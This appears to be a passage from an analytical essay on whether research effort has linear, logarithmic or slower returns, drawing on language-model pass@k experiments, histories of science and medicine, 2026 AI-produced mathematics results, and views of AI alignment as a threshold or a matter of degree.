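Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the part of this record in which Pythia, a family of small open models, attempted 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The data showed this exponential pattern on each problem. But coverage of the whole set rose much more slowly, roughly following

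coverage after k attempts = exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are constants for each model. The exponent b ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share is close to a × k^(−b), which is a power law. With b = 0.37, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unsolved share only to 43% of what it was.

The mix of difficulties explains the difference. After k attempts at each problem, a model has solved most of those with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates near zero is C × p^(b−1), then for large k

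unsolved share ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k requires this particular density of very hard problems. If success rates are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower progress.

A log-uniform spread is the limiting case, b = 0. The density is then proportional to 1/p, which can't continue all the way to zero, so there has to be a lowest success rate, q. Let w = ln(1/q). On a problem with success rate p, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of a solution. Multiplying by the density 1/(wp) cancels the p, and integrating from q to 1 gives

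coverage added by attempt k + 1 at every problem = (1 − q)^(k+1) / ((k + 1)w)

When k is far below 1/q, this is almost exactly 1/((k + 1)w), so coverage grows logarithmically with k. Beyond 1/q, the model is running out of unsolved problems and the gains fall exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the same distribution only for very large k, so they found neither a power law nor a logarithmic curve.

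The table compares a log-uniform spread with the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted constants give for the largest and smallest Pythia models.

| Attempts per problem | Log-uniform, from one in a million to 1 | Largest Pythia model | Smallest Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 21.2% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 47% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% | 73% | 12% |
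| 10,000 | 70.8% | 87% | 26% |

The log-uniform column matches the earlier example of a single problem with an unknown chance of success per try, except that the average is over actual problems instead of a planner's beliefs.

For the largest Pythia model, the gain per doubling of attempts peaks at 9.4 points after about 46 attempts. It stays within a fifth of that peak from about 9 attempts to about 350, so returns are roughly logarithmic in this range. For the smallest model, each tenfold increase in attempts, up to 10,000, added more than the last.

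An appendix to *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in modules, defines a problem's difficulty as 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to solve it. Coverage plotted against the logarithm of k is then approximately the cumulative distribution of log-difficulty. The fitted formula corresponds to a Gumbel distribution, which has a single lopsided hump. The difficulties in these experiments therefore form a smooth, wide hump, the shape Cotton-Barratt expected for people's beliefs about difficulty.

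This isn't independent evidence that the difficulties of research problems are spread out in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that striking patterns such as power laws attract more attention. AI systems now also attempt large batches of open mathematical problems, whose difficulties nobody chooses.

### Slower than logarithmic

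Stronger models start further along the hump. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe coverage in the Brown record as climbing log-linearly over four orders of magnitude. On MATH, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved 27% of problems with one attempt and 98% with 10,000, an average of 5.3 points per doubling. But the gains were probably larger at the start. A beta distribution, which Bay and Yearick use as a model of difficulty, would give coverage of about 59% after 10 attempts, 79% after 100 and 89% after 1,000 with the mean and spread they estimate. That is slower than logarithmic. (If every problem had the same 27% chance, ten attempts would have been enough for 96%.)

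The slowdown is clearer on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5's coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32. The five doublings in the number of runs added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI expected from this trend that coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, it picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and the model solved none of them.

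The ceiling was specific to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten extra runs of a later model together solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier. One run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

Extrapolating such curves is risky because a few very hard problems can have little effect on the early part of the curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the unsolved share may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. Suppose the share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten, but is still 5% after 1,000. Almost all of that 5% comes from the second term, which made up only a tenth of the total after one attempt.

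*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that a few attempts per problem provide little information about this tail. With n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine only the means of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the difficulty distribution. Even with unlimited problems, very different tails can usually fit the same counts. For the larger Llama 3 model on MATH, results from 16 attempts per problem would be compatible with unsolved shares at 1,000 attempts that differ by a factor of about 2,600. In another set in the Brown record, the model never solved 87 of 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. The record can't distinguish problems that the model would solve once in a million attempts from those it would never solve.

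### Staying with a problem or moving on

Someone with many problems also has to decide how long to persist with each. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to allocate a fixed number of attempts. One is to keep trying each problem until the model solves it. The other is to try the problem at the front of a queue once, remove it if the model solves it, and otherwise move it to the back.

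Suppose the unsolved share falls as k^(−α), where α is the same exponent as b above. The chance that a randomly chosen problem needs more than t attempts is then about t^(−α). If a model has t attempts in total and keeps trying each problem until it solves it, it will typically meet a problem that needs more than t attempts after about t^α problems, and it will use all its remaining attempts on that problem. If α is below 1, the number of problems solved therefore grows only as t^α. Meir and colleagues measured α = 0.34 for a small Llama model on one set of programming problems, so ten times as many attempts would solve only 2.2 times as many problems. If α is above 1, the average number of attempts per problem is finite, and growth is eventually linear.

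If the pool is so large that no problem comes up twice, moving on gives linear growth for any α, because every attempt goes to a fresh problem and succeeds at the average single-attempt rate. No other way of allocating independent attempts does better, because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 50% per attempt and the other half 1%. An attempt has a 25.5% chance of solving a fresh problem, a 17.4% chance if the problem has already resisted one attempt, and a 2.6% chance if it has resisted five. Staying with each problem until it is solved takes an average of 51 attempts per solution, while moving on takes about four.

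In a finite pool, the queue does come round again. If there are N problems, then after n rounds

problems solved = N × coverage after n attempts

total attempts ≈ N × (sum of the unsolved shares before each round)

For 1,000 problems with the log-uniform spread from the table, this gives:

| Rounds completed | Total attempts | Problems solved | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
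| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 72 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 8,600 | 212 | 0.84% |
| 100 | 69,700 | 375 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 530,600 | 542 | 0.016% |

Growth is linear during the first round, which solves only 7% of the problems. By the tenth round, each doubling of total attempts adds about 55 problems, so returns are close to logarithmic. With a pool of a million problems, growth would stay linear for a million attempts. As with the easiest-first formula, the straight part of the curve lasts only while many easy problems remain, but here the model doesn't have to identify them.

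*Give Up to Get More* (2026) reaches the same policy of cycling through the unsolved problems when a checker reports each success. The best plan changes if someone who knows the success rates must fix the number of attempts in advance. Attempt k + 1 at a problem with success rate p adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it, so the planner should add attempts to each problem until this gain falls to a level shared by all the problems. If that level is 1%, a problem with p = 90% gets 2 attempts, one with 50% gets 6, one with 10% gets 22 and one with 2% gets 35, but a problem with p below 1% gets none. Harder problems should get more attempts only up to a certain difficulty, which rises as the budget grows.

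### The measured savings

Meir and colleagues recorded up to 100 attempts per problem, then repeatedly shuffled the record to simulate both strategies. They used HumanEval (164 programming problems), GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems) and 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The table shows coverage for the small Llama model when the total budget is one, three or five times the number of problems.

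| Problem set and strategy | Budget of 1 per problem | 3 per problem | 5 per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, staying | 9.3% | 24.5% | 39.8% |
| HumanEval, moving on | 63.7% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| GSM8K, staying | 33.6% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K, moving on | 81.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, staying | 10.4% | 30.3% | 50.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, moving on | 46.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |

They also reanalysed 250 runs by Brown and colleagues on each of 266 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a whole session of searching and editing code. Solving 5% of the issues took 3,340 attempts when staying and 95 when moving on. Solving 25% took 16,165 and 922. Across the range, staying cost 18 to 38 times as much money as moving on.

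The measured curves don't have the shapes that the theory predicts for an endless pool. On SWE-bench Lite, the staying strategy needed between about 3,100 and 3,500 attempts to solve each further 5% of the issues, so its returns were nearly linear. Moving on had diminishing returns, as successive 5% gains took 95, 87, 111, 243 and 386 attempts. The staying strategy's returns were probably nearly linear because it took the issues in random order and the record stops at 250 attempts per issue, so no single issue could use up the budget. Moving on solved the easy issues first, which left the harder ones for later. Its curve was less straight but much higher, and the height is what matters when choosing between the two strategies.

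Switching problems after every attempt also worked better than switching after several. On HumanEval, with an average budget of one attempt per problem, coverage fell from 64% to 11% when the model made up to eight attempts before moving on. With an average budget of five, it fell from 88% to 52%.

### When nobody can check the answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct one. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on keeps its advantage with an imperfect checker, provided that the rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than 1. But checking errors reduce the maximum coverage. With a checker that accepted a quarter of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, coverage of GSM8K levelled off at 90% under both strategies instead of 99%. Staying did better at first than with a perfect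 checker, because false acceptances made the model move on from hard problems.

When there is no checker, a common method is voting, which returns the answer that appears most often. In one experiment that Bay and Yearick analyse, a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. Voting had reached that level after about 64 attempts. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, further attempts only make voting more likely to return that answer.

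Bay and Yearick also describe a "correlation ceiling", which limits how precisely repeated attempts can estimate a model's average score but doesn't limit coverage. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. In the Brown record the correlation is between 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem provide only about as much information about the average score as two independent observations. (This uses the formula given earlier for correlated subproblems.) Once each problem's difficulty is taken into account, almost no correlation remains, with a value of about 0.0007 across five separate sessions of the 500-problem experiment.

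### How research differs from repeated attempts

Each attempt starts afresh, so a model loses nothing by leaving a problem and coming back later. But research often needs a long stretch of work before success is possible. Spreading effort thinly can then solve nothing, as when effort is split evenly among subproblems of similar difficulty. Moving on quickly therefore makes sense only when a short effort has some chance of success.

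Researchers also learn from their failures, which Kazdan and colleagues' model explicitly excludes. Meir and colleagues tested this in a limited way on GSM8K by showing the model its previous wrong answer before the next attempt. At a budget of one attempt per problem, this feedback raised a larger Llama model's coverage from 25% to 40% when it stayed with each problem, but moving on without feedback reached 93%. Adding feedback to the moving-on strategy made little difference. However, there is little to learn from failing a grade-school problem, and in none of these experiments does solving one problem help with the next. In a research field, a new method can make many of the remaining problems easier at once, as when the Barbados sugarcane breeders improved all their later crosses by choosing better parents.

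The experiments give no credit for a partly correct answer either, so they test bundles of all-or-nothing problems and provide no evidence about graded benefit.

Finally, coverage treats all problems as equally valuable, which favours a strategy that collects the easy ones. Suppose instead that value is proportional to difficulty, so that a problem with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt is worth 100 times as much as one with a one-in-ten chance. Every attempt at an unsolved problem then has the same expected value, however many earlier attempts have failed. Retrying a problem and moving to a new one would do equally well on average, and expected returns would grow linearly with the number of attempts until the model ran out of unsolved problems.

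## Records of research output and of solved mathematical problems

The evidence about real research fields comes from their histories, because nobody can rerun a field thousands of times as experimenters can rerun a language model on a benchmark. Researchers compare a count of results with the people or money that went in. The same field can show linear, logarithmic or even slower returns, depending on which results they count.

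### All results and first-rate results

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate results in a scientific field is proportional to log Q, where Q is the total number of results. He proposed that the number at each intermediate grade is proportional to Q^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in total output, with every constant of proportionality set to 1.

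| Grade | Rule | Q = 10,000 | Q = 100,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results | Q | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10-fold |
| Lower intermediate | Q^0.75 | 1,000 | 5,623 | 5.6-fold |
| Higher intermediate | Q^0.5 | 100 | 316 | 3.2-fold |
| First-rate | log₁₀ Q | 4 | 5 | 1.25-fold |

If each researcher produces the same number of papers throughout, counting papers will show linear returns to effort, while counting only first-rate results will show logarithmic returns. Rescher (2006) states more generally, in *Quality Retardation*, that higher-quality information accumulates more slowly.

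A rising standard could produce part of this pattern. If the quality of results always followed the same distribution and "first-rate" meant meeting a fixed standard, ten times as many results would include ten times as many first-rate ones. If a first-rate result instead had to be a record, better than everything before it, the expected number would rise only from 9.8 to 12.1 as Q goes from 10,000 to 100,000. A count of great discoveries could therefore grow logarithmically because historians keep raising the standard, because the important problems are running out, or both. The difference matters to a funder, since a result that would have been first-rate a century ago may be just as useful today.

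*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the principle on publication records from 19th-century mathematics and physics. Higher grades of output did grow more slowly, and the two disciplines behaved alike. The logarithmic law fitted except in the early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

The easiest-first model of a field has a similar phase early on, just after its curve stops being straight. In the field of 100 problems with difficulties from 1 to 125, the first 40 units of resources solve 22 problems and the first 160 solve 45, so four times the resources solve about twice as many problems, as on a square-root curve. The next fourfold increase, to 640 units, raises the total only to 71. The resemblance is loose because the model counts problems of equal value, while Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors.

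He also compared changes in the logarithm of manpower with changes in the number of first-rate contributors. The ratio of the two changes fluctuated strongly instead of staying constant, and he took this as a sign that science advances in cycles. Some fluctuation would occur even without cycles, because first-rate contributors are few. If a doubling of effort brings five of them on average, and they appear independently, chance alone will often produce three or seven.

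Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns for new formulas, theorems and axioms in 19th-century mathematics. He therefore suggests also reading Rescher's principle as a principle of scientific "mass production", in which the number of routine results grows as fast as effort but the number of top results grows more slowly.

### Drug approvals, experience curves and quality of life

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt supported his theory of fields with evidence from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the past progress of research. Of these, only drug approvals are clearly a count of solved problems. A regulator either approves a drug or doesn't, and each drug has its own difficulty, so the record resembles a bundle of all-or-nothing subproblems whose benefits add up.

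Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. On a logarithmic curve, the number of drugs per dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far. The record would therefore fit the curve if total spending had doubled every nine years, growing by about 8% a year. The number of approvals per year would then have stayed constant.

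The trend broke around 2010, when approvals rose modestly. But Scannell adds that each new drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. If approvals per dollar rose by half while eligible patients per drug fell by a third, each dollar would still help only as many people as before.

Counts of new drug approvals also leave out some of the graded benefit. *biotech questions* (2024) gives the example of Humira, a drug for autoimmune diseases that the American regulator has approved for nine separate uses. A count of new drugs includes only the first. The essay also notes that the ratio of drugs to dollars doesn't separate fewer successes from higher costs, and that people ultimately want to know how much longer and better patients live for the money.

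Experience curves, the second kind of evidence, measure graded improvement. They describe products whose unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. With a 20% reduction, a product that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. The constant proportional reduction looks logarithmic, but the savings shrink from $20 to $16 to about $13. In addition, the resource in these curves is past production, much of which is repetition, and Cotton-Barratt's model of one-off problems leaves repetition out.

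Quality of life is also graded, and it reflects wealth and politics as well as many solved and half-solved problems. Past research progress could be all-or-nothing or graded, depending on whether the historian counts discoveries or measures something like the accuracy of an instrument. So most of this evidence consists of smooth measures of improvement. It can support logarithmic returns as a description of fields, but it doesn't show that problems with thresholds at scattered difficulties cause those returns.

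### Life expectancy and weather forecasts

Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, examined two graded measures in more detail. One is record life expectancy, which is the life expectancy of women in the country where it is highest in a given year. It has risen in a nearly straight line for more than a century and a half, by about 2.4 years per decade. Health care spending has grown roughly exponentially for at least half a century, so Gros concludes that life expectancy grows with the logarithm of resources. If spending doubled every 15 years, for example, each doubling would coincide with a 3.6-year rise in record life expectancy.

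It is harder to say that the spending caused the increase. Any benefit that rises steadily over time will look logarithmic when plotted against a resource that grows exponentially, even if the resource has no effect. Gros attributes the early gains to simple hygiene, later ones to immunology and antibiotics, and recent ones to massive investment in drugs and medical technology. That fits the idea that people take the easiest opportunities first. But a proper test would need countries or periods in which spending departed from its trend, to see whether the trend in life expectancy changed as well.

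Gros's other measure is the reliability of weather forecasts, based on data from the German weather service. The error halved about every ten years for one-day forecasts and about every 40 years for seven-day forecasts. Computing power doubled about every 18 months, so halving the error took about 100 times as much computing power for one-day forecasts and about 100 million times as much for seven-day forecasts. Gros defines accuracy as the inverse of the error, so accuracy is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day ones. He acknowledges that better models and data also contributed, so these exponents don't isolate the effect of computers.

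The shape of the returns depends on the scale. Suppose that the error in a one-day forecast starts at 8%:

| Computing power | Error | Reliability | Accuracy (1/error) | Halvings of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 4% | 96% | 25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 98% | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 100 | 3 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power adds half as many points of reliability as the last, so reliability grows more slowly than logarithmically. Accuracy on Gros's scale grows faster than logarithmically, because each increase adds twice as much as the last. Of these measures, only the number of times the error rate has halved grows logarithmically. A farmer deciding when to harvest might care about reliability, while someone insuring against rare errors might care about the ratio between error rates.

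This graded measure also has a threshold. Gros notes that forecasts scoring below 60% are essentially useless, so improving a ten-day forecast from 30% to 50% would have little practical value. One could instead count how many days ahead forecasts remain useful, which would make each extra day a separate all-or-nothing problem. He cites a suggestion that useful forecasts two to three weeks ahead may be practically impossible at any reasonable cost.

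Gros infers from the diminishing returns in both cases that agencies should favour small and medium-sized projects. On a square-root curve, one project with 100 units of funding produces 10 units of progress, while four projects with 25 units each produce 20 in total. But this works only if each project has its own curve and starts at the beginning of it. Gros's data describe whole fields over time. Four teams working separately on tomorrow's forecast would share one curve, and splitting the budget between them wouldn't make the remaining work easier.

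### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics seems better suited to studying all-or-nothing benefit, because a proof is either complete or not. Kwa argues in a footnote to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that mathematics has roughly logarithmic returns. Records of how long conjectures take to prove suggest that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of them each year. The number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially over time, so the yield has stayed steady while effort grew exponentially, which looks like logarithmic returns.

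For a fixed list of conjectures, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Let λ be the yearly rate at which mathematicians prove the conjectures that are still open, and let g be the yearly growth rate of effort. After t years, the share of the list still open is e^(−λt). If effort has been growing at rate g for a long time, total effort so far grows at that rate too, and relative to its level at the start it is R = e^(gt). Combining the two gives

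share solved = 1 − R^(−λ/g)

While most of the list is open, the solved share is close to (λ/g) ln R, but it falls below that logarithmic curve as more problems are solved. If λ is 1% a year and g is 3%, a logarithmic curve with the same starting slope would add 23.1 percentage points per doubling of total effort and pass 100% during the fifth doubling. The solved share instead rises by 20.6 points in the first doubling, 16.4 in the second, 13.0 in the third and 10.3 in the fourth, because each doubling solves about a fifth of the remaining problems.

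This is the Pareto version of Cotton-Barratt's model and the power law from the benchmark experiments. Kwa's conclusion therefore still holds for a conjecture that remains open, because each further doubling has the same 20.6% chance of solving it. The returns to the whole list diminish faster, because fewer conjectures remain to be solved after each doubling.

Mathematicians also keep proposing new conjectures, and the answer depends heavily on how many they propose. The table starts with 1,000 open conjectures, uses the same rates, and shows the number of proofs after 92 years, when total effort has reached 16 times its original level.

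| Supply of new conjectures | Proved after 92 years | Total returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 603 | Slower than logarithmic |
| Enough to keep 1,000 open | 924 | Logarithmic |
| Enough for the number open to grow 3% a year | 5,000 | Linear |

In the middle case, mathematicians prove ten conjectures every year, so Kwa's argument is exactly right. In the last case, the number of open conjectures grows as fast as the number of mathematicians, so each conjecture always receives the same attention. We would then expect a constant yearly chance of a proof if every year of work on a conjecture had the same chance of success, regardless of how many years came before. So the same record of waiting times is compatible with logarithmic returns if attention to each conjecture has grown exponentially, and with linear returns if mathematicians have spread out over more conjectures. Telling these apart would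 require measuring the effort spent on individual conjectures, and the number of years a conjecture stays open is a poor substitute for that.

Lists of famous conjectures also leave out the easiest problems. A question answered within a month rarely gets a name, so a conjecture usually joins the list after some attempts to solve it have failed. This makes proofs look slower than they are across all mathematical questions, and it removes the part of the curve where returns would be highest.

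A reader of Kwa's post guessed that a single student would need about 10 hours for a very large multiplication by hand, 100 hours of study for a typical olympiad problem, 3,000 hours for a typical research question and more than 100,000 for one far ahead of its time. That range covers four powers of ten, wide enough for a long stretch of logarithmic returns, but the figures are one person's guesses, and much of the time is training that would also help with other problems.

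Another reader argues that people tend to redefine problems so that they are mostly unsolved at present. Hardly anyone describes global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Likewise, if editors delete every solved problem from a list of unsolved problems, the list is always 0% solved, however fast the field progresses.

### Partial results in mathematics

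Even in mathematics, much of the benefit is graded. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists problems that language models have ranked by importance. The October 6, 2026 edition describes 243 of the 500 as open with subcases solved, and 238 simply as open. A proof of a special case can be useful to someone who needs only that case, and it may help prove the full conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis went from a partial result to a full proof within two months. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function that lie in a vertical strip, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model then proved that there are none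 in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

The intermediate result was valuable on its own. It limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis lowers this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the error is at most about 10^14 after the first proof and about 10^8 after the second. Four other papers that OpenAI released at the same time cite the intermediate result. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". So even experts on a problem can be wrong about whether its benefit will come all at once.

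### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

The intermediate result was part of a release of 722 papers by the same model, which OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the papers as sorted into 372 groups. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

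The 372 successes include both all-or-nothing and graded benefit, so this is not quite the experiment that the theory of fields needs, although it covers thousands of real research problems and the numbers of attempts and successes are known. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes them as results that either resolve a problem or make substantial progress on it. Leech and colleagues report that 63% (about 234) are full solutions and another 27% (about 100) solve special cases.

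| How to count a result | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 5.9% |
| Special cases worth half a solution | 7.1% |
| Any published progress worth a full solution | 9.3% |

Checking the proofs makes little difference to these figures. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can verify. But the choice between all-or-nothing and graded credit changes the total by more than half.

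The larger obstacle is that one round of attempts gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to estimate a slope. Suppose OpenAI had run all 4,000 prompts a second time. If the model had a 5.9% chance of fully solving each problem, the second round would have solved about 220 more. If the chances followed a log-uniform distribution, it would have solved about 117 more, half as many as the first round. If the model was certain to solve some problems and had no chance with the rest, it would have solved no more. The published count is consistent with all three possibilities.

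The figures for effort may also leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of computing per result on the Pro version of ChatGPT, its chatbot, but this omits the failures if it covers only the published results. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, or 32 per published result and 51 per full solution. A model might well spend longer on problems it can't solve, which would raise these figures. The intermediate result on the Riemann hypothesis is another exception, since OpenAI said that it didn't come from the standard procedure.

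OpenAI's release does at least give the number of problems the model attempted. In August the company had published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, each of the ten solutions would have cost $20,000 once the failures were counted.

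The success rate also depends on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% in October with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. People have tried and failed to solve every problem on an open list, but a list might include both questions that thousands of people have tried and questions that three specialists once mentioned. Without knowing the mix, nobody can infer the distribution of difficulty from either percentage.

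The problems weren't independent, either. One of the papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. This question is known as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. The benchmark experiments excluded this kind of help between problems, which can make later problems easier to solve but also means that one mistake could invalidate several results.

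### The hundred most-discussed problems

In December 2026 djbinder reported that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

This breaks the steady yearly rate in Kwa's argument. The average from 1992 to 2025 was less than one problem a year, and the new pace is equivalent to 64 a year. If difficulties follow the Pareto distribution from the earlier example, in which each doubling of total effort solves a fifth of the remaining problems, solving 32% of a list would take a little over three times the effort that mathematicians had already put in. With a thicker tail, in which each doubling solves only 7%, it would take about 40 times as much. These multiples depend on the assumed distribution and don't measure what the AI companies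 spent. There is also no common unit for converting an hour of computing into an hour of a mathematician's time.

The AI systems improved from month to month as effort increased, and a better model achieves more with each attempt. A rise in solutions during 2026 could therefore reflect more effort (movement along a curve), better models (a shift to a higher curve) or both. To isolate returns to effort, a company would have to run the same model on the same list of problems at several levels of effort and publish the failures too.

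The famous problems seem to have been solved at least as fast as the obscure ones. The October release covered 90 of the 500 problems in the ProofAtlas ranking. If all 500 were among the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, the model obtained results on 18% of them and on only 8% of the rest. Rescher's law might lead one to expect the most important results to come more slowly. But the comparison doesn't show that important problems are easy, because companies have good reason to give famous problems more computing time, as OpenAI may have done for the zeta function, and famous problems have more published partial results to build on.

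Only a minority of the successes were counterexamples, which can settle a conjecture without much theory. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. In the October release the share was 21%.

Mentions in papers are a rough guide to value, and a count of 32 gives every problem equal weight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have sorted into tiers of significance, partly because not all results matter equally. The page calls the results AI systems had achieved by July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Because the tiers are assigned before anyone solves the problems, a later count could show whether the number of solved problems grows more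 slowly in the top tier than in the others, without historians changing the standard afterwards. ProofAtlas would allow a similar count because it keeps resolved problems available with their original ranks.

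## AI alignment as one threshold, a matter of degree or a bundle of problems

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. Some researchers expect anything less than a robust solution to fail, while others expect each improvement to lower the risk of catastrophe a little. Research programmes tend to treat alignment as a bundle of separate problems. These three views imply different curves of returns to research. Drug research has a long record of approvals to check such curves against, but alignment has no comparable record of successes.

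### Three pictures and the people who hold them

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for something close to a threshold in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He wrote it as a dialogue about a company building drones that buy and sell goods. The company must stop criminals from tricking the drones into giving away money. The dialogue's security expert puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. By contrast, similar work might raise another project's chance from 15% to 30% or even 80%.

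On this logistic curve, equal steps of progress multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If the odds start at a million to one against, six fivefold improvements raise the chance of success to only 1.5%, and four more raise it to 91%. Over a wide range of progress, the curve therefore looks like a threshold, although it rises smoothly.

Returns to resources then depend on how much effort each improvement takes. If doubling total effort doubles the odds of success, returns are linear while the chance of success is low, because each unit of effort adds the same amount to it. If each fivefold improvement in the odds takes the same amount of effort, each unit adds more than the last until the chance of success reaches 50%.

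The expert in the MIRI dialogue expects little from partial effort because every part of a system that an attacker can reach, and every part connected to those, has to be secure. Success therefore requires solving every subproblem. Testing can also make progress look greater than it is, since it finds the bugs that affect many users but misses rare ones that an adversary will look for.

When a software failure would destroy nothing important, the expert recommends fixing bugs as they appear. Some argue that developers of advanced AI may not have this option, because if failure means that humans permanently lose control, the first critical attempt has to work. That would make the benefit all-or-nothing, but the chance of success could still rise gradually as research proceeds, as it can for other all-or-nothing problems.

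People who treat alignment as a matter of degree usually have that gradual rise in mind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, puts the chance of losing control at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. One of the project's proposals is a cap of 1% a month for each company. A cap like this makes most sense if safety work can lower the risk before alignment is completely solved.

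Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Several other leaders of AI companies soon supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. However, supporting a slowdown doesn't imply belief in a particular curve, since someone who believes in a threshold might also want more time to reach it.

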